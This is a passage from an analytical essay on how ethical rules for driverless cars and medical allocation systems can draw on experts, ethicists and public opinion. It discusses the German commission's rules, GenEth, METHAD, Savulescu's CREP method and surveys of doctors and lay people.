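The ninth rule deals with accidents that a car can no longer avoid. Its ban on distinctions by age and other personal features is perfectly clear, but the rest is harder to follow:

- It is forbidden to offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable."
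- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it heads for five pedestrians, and it can miss them only by swerving into a sixth. A program that minimises injuries would swerve, while a program that never offsets one person against others would presumably stay on course. The Moral Machine team argued in Behavioral Scientist that the commission had joined these two contradictory opinions in one recommendation, which nobody could act on. This slightly overstates the contradiction, since the commission said only that programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but a manufacturer still needs to know whether to program the car to swerve.

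The commission's defence depends on the choice being made before any accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If each of the six pedestrians is equally likely to end up in any of the six positions, each has a 5/6 chance of being hit if the car stays on course and a 1/6 chance if it swerves. All six would therefore want the car to swerve, including the one it will later hit. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Lütge points out in the interview that the hijacked plane is different because the people on board are already identifiable.

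The commission made this argument conditional on the programming reducing the risk to every road user equally. Real traffic is unlikely to meet that condition. If cars swerve away from groups, people who usually walk with friends or children gain a good deal, while somebody who always walks alone gains nothing and will sometimes be hit instead. The lone walker may benefit from other parts of the program, but the commission did not work this out.

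The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, even in an emergency. Yet a car that follows the general program will do that at the moment of the accident, while its sensors track all six pedestrians. If the ban on offsetting victims applies to what the car does on the road, the permission to reduce injuries covers very little. If the ban applies only to choosing named victims in advance, it forbids almost nothing that a programmer would do.

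The commission saw a possible exception when several people are already in immediate danger. It thought it might then be reasonable to require the course of action that would kill the fewest people. It did not settle when this exception applies, admitted that its members had reached no consensus, and recommended further research. For the car with failed brakes, a programmer would have to know whether the lone pedestrian counts as already in danger.

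### Why the commission stopped there

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, use the German rules to argue that committees become inconclusive when they reach contested trade-offs. Another of their examples is the trade-off between passengers and pedestrians, where, according to a later explanation of the rules, software may neither save the driver unconditionally nor put the driver's wellbeing last. Awad and colleagues find this inconclusiveness understandable, because members have to stand behind a collective answer even when they disagree with it, and choosing between defensible options is a large responsibility for a few people.

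This objection is partly right. The commission was vague where its own members disagreed, but it took a firm position on age that many people outside it would have rejected. Expert bodies can therefore settle some controversial questions, as long as the experts themselves agree.

The commission left some questions open because, under its eighth rule, a choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to standardise it in advance. A court can look back at a driver's split-second decision and find that he acted unlawfully without being to blame, but a programmer cannot write that kind of judgment into a car beforehand. A precise rule would also have required information that no car had. The commission added that cars could not yet predict the results of a crash reliably enough for the textbook dilemmas to arise in that form.

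This is a good reason not to write a detailed table of who should die, but it does not explain the conflict within the ninth rule, because reducing the number of injuries is already a general policy. The commission suggested that a public agency study real accidents and learn from them. Lütge wanted a neutral body to maintain a catalogue of scenarios with accepted standards, and perhaps to test cars against it before they go on sale. Either proposal would pass the question to another group of experts, though one with more evidence.

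The members' interests may also have influenced the commission. It held that a manufacturer should not be liable for a death caused by an automated system if it had done everything that could reasonably be expected to make the system safe. Daimler and Volkswagen no doubt welcomed this. But the commission applied the same principle to airbags and seat belts, and its members included a consumer representative. The report names each member's employer, so readers can judge the influence of these interests, which they can't do with an anonymous survey.

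Engineers told the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. The members nevertheless concluded that people must be able to switch the automation off, and that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. The engineers' evidence could not settle that judgment about freedom. Defenders of expert commissions can fairly reply that this is why philosophers, lawyers and a bishop were there, but they then give up the claim that knowledge of cars is what qualifies someone to decide.

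### Software that learns from ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into a general principle. In one example, the decision is whether a car should take over from its driver. An ethicist scores each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, then says which action is better.

Suppose a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The ethicist thinks the car should leave the driver alone. That option scores the same as taking control on the duty to stay in lane, and 2 points higher on respect for the driver's autonomy. If the driver instead keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, the ethicist prefers taking control, which scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on autonomy.

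GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it would approve any action. It then raises the minimum scores until the principle approves every action that the ethicist preferred and none that the ethicist rejected. When one set of minimums cannot do this, the program adds an alternative set. With Δ for one action's lead over the other on a duty, these two cases produce the principle that an action is preferable if

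(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1.

Under this rule, an action is preferable if it is clearly better at keeping the car in its lane, or if it is not clearly worse on either duty. The Andersons' full set of six driving cases produced a principle with five alternative conditions like these. Anyone who objects to part of the principle can trace that part back to the cases behind it and see which duties the ethicist thought were at stake, which isn't possible with a record of clicks on a website.

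To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 88% of the time (123 of 140 answers), and at least three of the five agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%. The test shows that GenEth can reproduce the judgments of a few ethicists, not that those judgments are correct.

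The Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulated care robot that chose among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medicine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

METHAD, a program built by Meier and colleagues, dealt with a wider range of hospital cases. The team decided against training it on surveys, and also rejected court judgments because what is legal can differ from what is ethical. It used 69 cases, mostly from collections in the medical ethics literature. Where a source gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a hospital ethics committee would most likely give. METHAD then learned how strongly each detail of a case should count for or against a treatment, and gave its advice as a number from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

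METHAD's answers matched the experts' in 92% of its training cases and 75% of new ones. It did badly when competent patients refused treatment that would greatly benefit them, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. The researchers then added more training examples in which the patient's refusal was decisive. They could recognise the error because ethicists largely agree about such patients, and the law in many places protects their choice.

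METHAD is now mostly of historical interest. Meier told Relias Media that the team never meant it to replace human decisions. Researchers have since compared experts' opinions with the answers of general-purpose language models. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) describes one such comparison, using 51 research ethics cases, each with a short expert opinion. AI companies similarly hire clinicians to assess chatbots' answers.

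Both of the older projects left out questions on which experts disagree. METHAD is based on a standard approach to medical ethics that has four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choices, and justice. Meier and colleagues left out justice because there is no consensus on how a society should distribute medical resources. The user has to decide, for example, whether a treatment costs too much. METHAD can advise on whether a patient should have a kidney transplant, but not on which of two patients should get the kidney.

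The Andersons turn this kind of restraint into a rule, arguing that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They repeated the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) and added that many everyday dilemmas for a care robot are not matters of life or death. The rule seems sensible for a robot that reminds people to take their pills, but a kidney exchange cannot wait for ethicists to agree, because a donor's kidney has to go to somebody. If the software does not choose between two patients, a doctor or an official must, and that person also needs a view about justice.

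## The case for combining the two

Ethicists cannot decide who gets a kidney while they disagree about justice, and surveying the public does not establish that its answer is right. Several researchers therefore want to divide the work between them. Experts could test the public's judgments against moral theories, decide alone and turn to the public only when they cannot agree, or describe the cases and leave the verdicts to the public. These arrangements give the public very different amounts of influence.

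### Testing what the public says

Savulescu and colleagues have worked out the most detailed proposal, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice, or CREP. It adapts the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. If she thinks that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, she has to give up one of those beliefs.

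CREP begins with the judgments of a whole population. It has five steps:

1. Researchers collect judgments through surveys or citizens' juries, which are small groups of lay people who hear evidence and discuss it.
2. They screen out unreliable answers, such as those that change with the wording of a question or the respondent's mood. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and resemble the population, and compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues call the remaining data "laundered."
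3. Deliberators check the remaining preferences against moral theories, principles and professional guidelines. A preference gains support from each one that it fits.
4. They discuss how to interpret the preferences and apply the principles. The group can include policy makers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people, and its members are supposed to leave their own intuitions out of it.
5. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

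Unlike Rawls's method, CREP leaves the theories unchanged, because its aim is to find a defensible policy, not to settle which theory is true. Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons for valuing agreement among theories. The first is that officials can justify a policy to more people if it fits several moral outlooks. The second, which they admit is more controversial, is that if nobody knows which theory is correct, it may be safest to do what most of them recommend. They would discard any preference, however popular, that all or most reasonable theories reject.

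### Four preferences about driverless cars

Savulescu and colleagues try the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine website: saving more people, saving the young and saving women. They add a fourth, saving people without disabilities, which the website did not test. One of the researchers had found this preference in separate research, even when the disability was mild.

They accept the Moral Machine data after screening it. The respondents were mostly young men, but no demographic group reversed any of the preferences, and visitors who saw only written descriptions answered like those who saw only pictures. People also seem to act on some of these preferences in real life, for example when age affects who gets an organ transplant.

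In the next step, Savulescu and colleagues consult three moral theories. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others, and the German commission's ban on personal distinctions reflects this view. Utilitarians want to maximize wellbeing. Contractualists, in the version used here, ask which rule people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing which of the people in the accident they would be.

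| Preference | Kantians | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Perhaps, for large gaps only |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects wellbeing | For only if the disability is very severe | Unresolved |

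The method works best when the people at risk differ by sex, because it gives officials a principled reason to ignore a preference that visitors around the world showed. It is much harder to apply to disability. Utilitarians would favour people without disabilities only if disability makes life go worse, and people who have never been disabled, including doctors, often misjudge this. Someone behind the veil of ignorance who might turn out to be either blind or sighted could reasonably prefer a coin toss, but someone who might turn out to be permanently unconscious would want the car to save the conscious person.

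The account of what contractualists would say about age draws on another survey, the "Intensive Care Lifeboat" study, which asked people which of two infants to save. Participants favoured the infant who would live much longer, but when the choice was between 40 more years and 41, they tended to toss a coin. The test is therefore less independent than it looks, because the theory meant to check the public's answers was partly based on other answers from the public.

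### Who picks the theories

The result also depends on which theories the deliberators consult. Savulescu and colleagues consider using the principles that are most common in the population, but prefer the theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. They have a good reason, since popularity alone would let widespread prejudices back in. But it means that philosophers choose the list of theories, and a small change to that list can greatly affect the result.

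Utilitarians and contractualists support the preference for saving more people, while Kantians oppose it. John Harris holds that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved. As Savulescu points out in his 2025 article, this implies tossing a coin to decide whether to rescue a lifeboat with one person or a lifeboat with five. If the deliberators also counted Harris's theory, the theories would be tied two to two.

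If Harris and the Kantians should count once because they belong to the same camp, the same may be true of utilitarians and contractualists. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which choices made behind the veil of ignorance closely matched utilitarian ones, and two theories that nearly always agree don't give each other much independent support.

None of this makes it wrong to save more people. In the lifeboat study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five people over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. The recommendation to save more people seems safe, but the public's near-unanimous agreement supports it more strongly than a two-to-one majority of moral theories does.

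Savulescu and colleagues also suggest that when theories conflict, deliberators can give more weight to those that better capture the public's views. This would count the public's views twice, because they would help determine the weight of the theories they are then tested against. It could also produce different rules in different countries. Savulescu suggests, as a "vast generalization", that Germans are more influenced by Kant and the English by utilitarianism.

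Another difficulty is that experts can add theories after seeing the survey results. Savulescu considers whether to give another 20 years of life to a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old. The public strongly favours the younger patient. Utilitarians have no reason to prefer either, since the gain is the same, and Harris's fair innings argument treats the two equally because neither has reached 70. Savulescu then proposes that the 35-year-old deserves more, having lived less. He also discusses the argument that death is worst for people who have invested heavily in plans they have not yet carried out, which would favour patients in their thirties or forties.

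These arguments are serious, though Savulescu does not claim that they settle the matter. But if experts can keep looking until they find a theory that agrees with the public, almost any public preference will pass their review. If they search harder for theories that support the preferences they like, they are choosing the outcome. Publishing the list of theories before the survey would remove much of this freedom.

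### What the screen removes

A critic could say the same of the second step, since experts might use screening to keep only the judgments they already agreed with. Whether this is fair depends on which faults the experts screen for. A researcher can detect a framing effect without an opinion about the right answer, by changing the wording for half the sample and seeing whether the results change. When the Moral Machine team let visitors set sliders instead of forcing a choice between two groups, the preference for saving women did not clearly remain. A stricter screen might have removed that preference before anybody consulted a theory.

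Removing prejudice is different, because nobody can classify a preference for executives over homeless people as a prejudice without first judging that social status should not count. Savulescu and colleagues put both kinds of removal in the same step, since they expect the screen to exclude intuitions that obviously fail the test of theory. This does no harm for racial preferences, but it could decide whether disability should count. As Savulescu and colleagues note, people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the public's preference as prejudice and might remove it before deliberation begins. People who think that some disabilities make life worse would let it through.

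Comparing what people say with what they do gives experts similar discretion. Savulescu and colleagues report that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. They conclude that such surveys are a limited basis for policy, though part of the gap may arise because women who choose to be tested differ from those who don't. Most people also approved of cars that save the most lives but said they would rather buy one that protects them. In this case, Savulescu and colleagues favor the principle of saving the most lives and want the law to restrain buyers. They may well be right in both cases, but treating one gap as evidence of what people really want and the other as selfishness requires a moral judgment.

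*Respectful Debiasing in Democratic Deliberation* evaluates three ways to deal with biased judgments while respecting the people who made them:

- Researchers improve the conditions under which people answer, then accept whatever they say.
- Researchers tell particular people that they may be biased and let them decide whether to change their answers.
- Researchers survey the public about what counts as bias and apply those standards to its judgments.

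Improving the conditions gives experts the least power but leaves sincere prejudice in place. Telling people about their biases is practical in a citizens' jury but hardly practical on a website with millions of visitors. Using the public's own standards answers the critic most directly, because experts no longer define prejudice. But a prejudiced public may have lax standards, so the people who most need protection would still depend on someone to overrule the majority.

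### Rationing ventilators

Savulescu's 2025 article presents a scheme he designed with Dominic Wilkinson for allocating ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic as an application of the method. The scheme's first stage is compulsory and is meant to save as many people as possible, so it favours patients whose chance of survival rises most with a ventilator and patients who need one for the shortest time.

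Suppose everyone waiting will die without a ventilator. If each patient has an 80% chance of surviving with one and needs it for two weeks, one machine can treat three patients in six weeks and will save 2.4 of them on average. If each has a 20% chance and needs it for six weeks, the same machine will save 0.2. The difference is twelvefold, which is why Savulescu objects to the usual practice of first come, first served.

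Later stages are optional. Officials could hold a lottery among the remaining patients, or consider the length and quality of life each would gain, their age, their responsibility for their illness, or historical injustice. Savulescu writes that CREP could in principle be used to choose among these options for a given population.

The team did not carry out the central step. Savulescu says they "did not attempt to create coherence" between moral theories and public values, although they had surveyed the public extensively. They made saving the greatest number compulsory because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine data and seemed the least controversial. But other preferences in their own surveys were harder to deal with. People also preferred patients without disabilities, and were willing to take a ventilator from someone with a poor outlook and give it to someone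 with a better one, which doctors rarely if ever do. To apply the method fully, the team would have had to accept or reject these preferences and explain why. The scheme therefore illustrates the kind of policy that CREP might produce, but is not much evidence that the method works.

### When the theories split

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. This is a large gap because hard cases usually divide the theories in this way. In their example, the three theories agree only about sex. Four years later, Savulescu wrote that it was still unclear how to decide whether to modify the theory or the intuition.

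Other writers would stop looking for the correct answer at this point and rely on a fair procedure. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes the best-known version, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care. Daniels thought that theories of justice are too general to settle particular disputes about rationing. The paper lists four conditions for a legitimate decision under this approach: officials publish their reasons, fair-minded people can recognise those reasons as relevant, the decision can be challenged, and regulation enforces the other three conditions. Benjamin Gregg, who teaches government at the University of Texas, similarly proposes combining expert bioethics committees with public deliberation. He argues that their decisions cannot be "correct" but can be legitimate.

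These conditions would improve almost any policy, but they are not enough to determine which policy to choose. A committee could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still be evenly divided over whether age should count.

### Letting the public break the tie

In the paper where they criticise the German commission as inconclusive, Awad and colleagues suggest that experts who cannot reach a consensus could use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker. This would produce a decision, and they expect it to promote democratic values and make people more willing to accept the technology. They also think people resent an authority telling them how to act in matters of life and death, especially when it isn't clear which view is right.

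The best argument for this arrangement is that it consults the public where expertise has the least to offer. If 14 well-informed people have studied the same evidence for months and still disagree, they probably disagree about values. But experts can also disagree about facts, such as how reliably a car can predict the result of a crash, and a public vote wouldn't help with that.

A tie is also hard to define for a committee. In the kidney exchange program, two sets of trades tie if they yield the same number of transplants. Whether a committee is tied depends on its voting rule, so whoever writes that rule determines how much influence the public has. If the committee must be unanimous, one member who knows that the public agrees with him can refuse every compromise and send the question to a survey. If a simple majority is enough, the public decides only when the members split evenly.

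The public would also have no say wherever the experts agree. The German commission banned distinctions by age with no recorded disagreement, so the public's strong preference for saving children would have had no effect. The commission was much less clear about passengers and pedestrians, where the public's preference was slight. CREP at least requires experts to consider a popular view and give reasons if they reject it.

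### Why not hold a referendum?

Officials who want the public to settle a question could simply hold a vote. *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, 2026) compares referendums with CREP, using the example of whether people who are partly responsible for their own illness should have lower priority for health care.

Tsiakiri and colleagues argue that a referendum gives only a coarse answer and risks a tyranny of the majority. One voter might hold heavy drinkers responsible only if they had refused help to stop, and another only when there are too few organs for everyone. Neither could express this on a yes-or-no ballot. CREP makes it possible to ask about such conditions, collect people's reasons, screen for prejudice and account for disagreement in the final policy. They conclude that CREP can provide stronger political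 legitimacy.

*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (2021), which concerns a consultation of 30,000 Dutch citizens about lockdowns, makes the same complaint about referendums: a vote for or against a proposal leaves no room for nuanced opinions that could improve it. But it also notes that referendums reach a larger and more diverse group because voting takes little effort, and that they can restore the legitimacy of measures that nobody discussed at the last election.

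Tsiakiri and colleagues' argument succeeds partly by definition. They hold that legitimacy requires policies to match public views that have been filtered for bias, and a referendum has no such filter. Someone who thinks legitimacy comes from giving each citizen an equal vote will not accept this standard. Their assessment is also not independent, because Savulescu helped to invent CREP. A binding referendum also gives voters a power that survey respondents lack, which is to reject experts' proposals.

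Citizens' juries avoid the crude ballot, but *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* argues that most deliberative groups are too small to show what a majority of the public would think after deliberating. With 50 randomly chosen members, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a 60% vote in favour could easily come from an evenly divided population. CREP can add a large survey, but most of the people who answer it will not have deliberated.

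Saunders (2026), in *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation*, points out that people with more free time are more likely to join such panels, and that members may depend heavily on the experts who advise them. Neither juries nor referendums include children or future generations. Saunders thinks bioethicists can speak for people without a vote, even against a majority. Because bioethicists are themselves unrepresentative, he doesn't propose giving them a veto. They might draft or comment on a policy that others would ratify. He argues only that this is compatible with democracy, not that it is required. CREP fits this model as long as elected politicians or voters actually decide on its recommendations and are free to reject them.

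### Experts describe the cases, and the public judges them

CREP brings in most of its experts after the public has answered. Awad and colleagues also propose a framework in which experts first choose the features and duties at stake and describe cases in which the duties conflict. Members of the public then say which action is better in each case, and a program extracts a rule from their answers. Experts could judge the cases instead, as they did for GenEth, the Andersons' earlier program.

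The paper illustrates this with a robot caregiver. The robot reminds a patient to take medicine, and the patient refuses. The robot can accept the refusal or contact a doctor. Its relevant duties are to minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. Accepting the refusal respects autonomy, but it gives up a benefit if the medicine only relieves symptoms, and it violates the more serious duty to minimise harm if the medicine prevents harm.

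As in GenEth, each option gets a score for each duty, and the program searches for a rule that selects every preferred action and no rejected one. Computer scientists call this technique inductive logic programming.

With Δ for the lead that calling the doctor has on a duty, the paper supposes that the program might arrive at this rule for calling:

Δharm ≥ 1 or (Δbenefit ≥ 2 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

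If the medicine offers a small benefit (a lead of 1), the robot accepts the patient's refusal. If the lead is 2, it calls the doctor, provided that doing so is worse for autonomy by no more than 1. If the medicine prevents any harm, the robot calls the doctor however much this conflicts with the patient's autonomy, because the first condition doesn't include autonomy. A reader can see this immediately and object to it.

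### What sixteen dilemmas produced

Awad and colleagues then tried the method on real answers. They took 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine in which a car would hit either one person or two. One side was male and the other female, and only one side was crossing legally. About 1,200 visitors had given 15,500 responses, and the researchers used the majority's answer to each dilemma. In all 16, the majority spared the people who were crossing legally, even when that meant saving one person instead of two.

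The rule should be very simple, because a single condition on legality would separate the majority's choices from the rejected ones in every dilemma. The paper scores legality by adding 1 for each law-abiding person spared and subtracting 1 for each law-breaker spared. Sparing one law-abiding person scores 1 and sparing two law-breakers scores −2, so the law-abiding side scores 3 higher. It also scores 3 higher when the choice is between two law-abiding people and one law-breaker.

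The rule in the preprint has extra conditions on sex and age. If a car must hit either a man or a boy, and both are crossing legally, the rule favours the boy. No visitor had made that choice, because none of the 16 dilemmas involved a choice between a child and an adult. Many rules fit the 16 cases, and the program's search procedure determined which one the car would follow.

The researchers used another procedure to produce a more readable policy. It starts with the strictest possible rule and loosens it only as far as each preferred action requires. But the preprint's worked example uses decisions from an invented policy, which the researchers had used to demonstrate the method, instead of the majority's answers. The resulting rule permits saving a woman who is crossing illegally by hitting two men who are crossing legally, which most visitors rejected. With the visitors' answers, the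 procedure would have required the preferred action to lead by 3 on legality. This mistake is easy to correct and does not count against the general idea, but it suggests that somebody should check an extracted rule against the original answers before a machine uses it.

Experts have a lot of influence in this framework before the public answers any questions, because they choose the features. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is debatable and often biased, and that it can strongly affect the outcome. They suggest that citizens could help to choose the features, with experts screening the suggestions, but leave the details to future work. The kidney study offers a partial model, because lay people named the features before anyone compared patients.

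### Facts for experts, values for the public

All three arrangements depend to some extent on separating facts from values. *Maintaining the Divide* defends a strict separation, in which the public plays a central role in decisions about values but officials largely exclude it from inquiries into the facts that a policy depends on. Questions of value and questions of fact have different standards of success. A fair vote may be a good way to decide how much age should matter, but it is a bad way to find out whether a vaccine works. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* describes a milder arrangement that is already common, in which scientists can make some policy decisions, but only within a constrained mandate.

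The strict version works well for factual mistakes, such as overestimating the danger of a skin cancer in remission. But many of the quantities that experts supply already contain a value judgment. During the pandemic, officials in Britain worried that age limits for ventilators would be unlawful discrimination. Doctors used "frailty" instead, which Savulescu describes as a proxy for a patient's chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life. Anyone who combines those three things in one category has to decide how much quality of life should count, even though frailty sounds like a medical measurement. If officials treated frailty as a fact and left it to doctors, the public would never get to consider that decision.

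The robot caregiver has the same problem. Someone has to decide whether missing a dose gives up a benefit of 1 or 2, and that choice determines whether the robot calls the doctor. A clinician can estimate how much pain the medicine would relieve, but choosing between 1 and 2 is partly a judgment about how bad pain is compared with being overruled.

Utilitarians' advice about driverless cars depends on how disability affects wellbeing. Excluding the public from factual inquiries would also exclude most disabled people from helping to answer that question.

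*A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* describes workshops in South Korea where officials asked lay panels what share of certain medical costs patients should pay. In the workshop on children's hospital care, over 60% of participants approved a rate of 5% after deliberation. The article also discusses whether such panels should set specific rates or only report which values conflict. Setting a rate requires both a value judgment about how much a society should do for sick children and facts about what the treatment costs and how families respond to the price.

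Officials could still divide the work if experts reported the effects of each option separately instead of combining them into one score. Doctors could give separate figures for a patient's chance of survival and expected years of life, along with patients' own reports of their quality of life, and lay people could then judge how much each factor should matter. Similarly, the Korean panel could have compared what several rates would cost families and the health system before it chose one.

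## How far experts, patients and the public disagree

Giving a decision to doctors instead of lay people changes the outcome only if the two groups would decide differently. Several research teams have asked both groups the same questions, and some of the differences they found are large. But the groups can differ because they care about different things or because they expect different things to happen, and only the first is a disagreement about values.

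### Swiss doctors and lay people

Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland online for *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*. They compared lay people, mostly from a market research panel, with general practitioners, medical students and other health professionals. Respondents advised an imaginary team of consultants that had 100 kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people in a flu epidemic, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people. For each shortage, they rated the fairness of nine allocation principles from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted ratings of 5 or more as "fair."

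For kidneys, 83.8% of lay people thought it fair to put the most urgent cases first ("sickest first"), and 69.5% thought it fair to go by time on the waiting list. Among general practitioners, 74.5% accepted sickest first and 72.6% accepted a combination of youth, prognosis and a lottery. Slightly more (79.7%) accepted prognosis alone, which gives the kidneys to the patients who would survive longest because of the transplant. Asked to name the single fairest principle, lay people chose sickest first for all three shortages, while general practitioners favoured the combination for kidneys.

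The table compares the doctors' odds of calling a principle fair with lay people's, adjusted for age, sex, religion, politics and health. A figure above 1 means doctors were more likely than lay people to call the principle fair.

| Principle | Kidneys | Hospital beds | Hip replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.06 (no clear difference) |
| Waiting list | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
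| Prognosis | 3.35 | 4.68 | 2.52 |
| Youngest first | 2.90 | 1.71 | 2.24 |
| Combination | 3.79 | 2.60 | 3.62 |

Odds ratios make such differences look larger than they are. If 79.7% of doctors call prognosis fair, the odds of a doctor doing so are 79.7 to 20.3, or about 3.9. Dividing by the odds ratio of 3.35 gives odds of about 1.2 for similar lay people, so roughly 54% of them would call it fair too. The two groups therefore mostly accept both urgency and prognosis but disagree about which matters more. That disagreement is still serious for anyone writing an allocation rule, because the two principles often favour different patients.

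Doctors and lay people hardly differed on other principles. Both thought it unfair to hold a lottery, to reward past volunteers, or to favour patients who help to pay. Only 44.3% of the doctors thought it fair to give hospital staff and other essential workers priority for beds in the epidemic, and lay people's ratings were not clearly different. Neither group strongly supported this priority, but Swiss rules for scarce pandemic drugs, a closely related case, do give priority to health workers.

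Some disagreements were among members of the public rather than between the public and experts. Doctors and lay people did not clearly differ on whether kidney allocation should favour patients who were not to blame for their condition, but political views made more difference. Each step to the right on an 11-point scale multiplied the odds of calling it fair to favour these patients by 1.13, which implies odds about 3.4 times as high at the right end as at the left. That difference is as large as the one between doctors and lay people on prognosis. A panel of lay people from one party could therefore misrepresent the public on this question more than a panel of doctors would.

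Which health professionals sit on the panel also matters. The medical students answered much like the general practitioners, but the other health professionals answered more like lay people. General practitioners do not allocate organs, so transplant specialists might have answered differently.

Krütli and colleagues suggest that knowledge best explains the gap on prognosis, because estimating a patient's chances takes medical training. This is doubtful, because the survey asked only whether the consultants should favour those likely to survive longest, which a lay person can answer without estimating anyone's survival. If clinical experience made the difference, students should have fallen between lay people and doctors, but their odds of endorsing prognosis for kidneys were 5.77 times those of lay people, higher than the doctors'. The margins of error overlap, so the students may not really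 have favoured prognosis more than the doctors did. Medical school may teach people to think in terms of outcomes, or attract people who already do.

The researchers similarly assume that doctors know the drawbacks of waiting lists, such as an advantage for well-off patients who can register early, and that lay people would like the principle less if they knew them too. This is plausible and would be easy to test by explaining the drawbacks to half of the lay sample, but the survey did not do this.

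Ethicists can disagree with both the public and doctors. Krütli and colleagues took most of their principles from a well-known article by the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, who reject both "sickest first" and waiting lists as morally unjustifiable. Most lay people and most doctors accepted "sickest first". Swiss organ law also ranks patients first by urgency, the lay public's favourite principle, and then by expected medical benefit, the doctors' favourite. It uses waiting time only to break ties.

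These respondents may not represent their groups. The market research panel covered people aged 25 to 65, which leaves out many people who need a new hip, and the doctors volunteered to answer.

### The young and the old

The best-known disagreement between experts and the public is about age. Most visitors to the Moral Machine website gave priority to the young, which the German commission banned. Both put human life before animals, as the website's team noted in Behavioral Scientist.

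A difference in factual belief cannot explain this disagreement, since the website told visitors who would die. The two groups may hold different values, but they were also doing different jobs. A visitor chose between two outcomes of one imaginary crash and had no responsibility for the result. The commission was writing a public rule under a constitution that protects human dignity. Some of its members might well have spared the child if they had visited the website in private, and some visitors might have hesitated to put their preference into law.

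Experts do not always resist giving priority to the young. In the Swiss survey, a majority of general practitioners called "youngest first" a fair way to allocate kidneys, while lay people rated it neither fair nor unfair. Doctors may be more comfortable considering age in transplantation because a younger patient usually has more years to gain from treatment, whereas a car crash involves no treatment decision. Whatever the reason, nobody can predict a panel's position on age just from knowing that its members are experts.

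### What lay people want from a liver program

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, asked how values should get into the system, a question that comes before the choice of weights. Their pilot survey covered 172 lay people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online research platform. It had no expert group, so the results can only be compared with existing policy.

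The researchers described a system that could either learn from past human decisions about who got a liver or follow specific objectives set by programmers. Of the participants, 40.7% preferred training on past decisions, 34.9% preferred programmed objectives, and 24.4% were neutral. The difference, about 70 people against 60, is too small to show which method the British public prefers.

The choice between training a program on past decisions and programming its objectives affects who supplies the values. A trained program reproduces the priorities of the transplant committees that made those decisions, including any biases, without anyone having to write the priorities down. Somebody has to choose programmed objectives, but a legislature or a citizens' panel could do so as easily as doctors could. Participants who preferred training were in effect leaving the value judgments to earlier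 committees, perhaps because they trusted them, or perhaps because they hadn't thought of it this way. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues say the answers are probably intuitive reactions more than considered opinions.

Participants also said which facts about a patient should affect priority. Half of them, chosen at random, imagined a committee making the decision and the other half imagined an AI, which made very little difference to their answers. Most wanted to give priority to patients who:

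- needed a liver more urgently, or were more likely to survive;
- would gain more years of life or a better quality of life;
- were younger;
- would take their medicine, and had drunk less alcohol or would drink less in future.

Most participants thought that crime, future contributions to society, social disadvantage and gender were irrelevant. The researchers note that the factors participants accepted match those in liver policies around the world.

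The survey asked whether each factor should count, not how much, so the public and the specialists who write such policies may agree less than the results suggest. The Swiss doctors and lay people would also have agreed on a list containing urgency and prognosis. They disagreed only in their ratings and in which single principle they chose as fairest. Checking a policy against public opinion therefore requires asking people about trade-offs.

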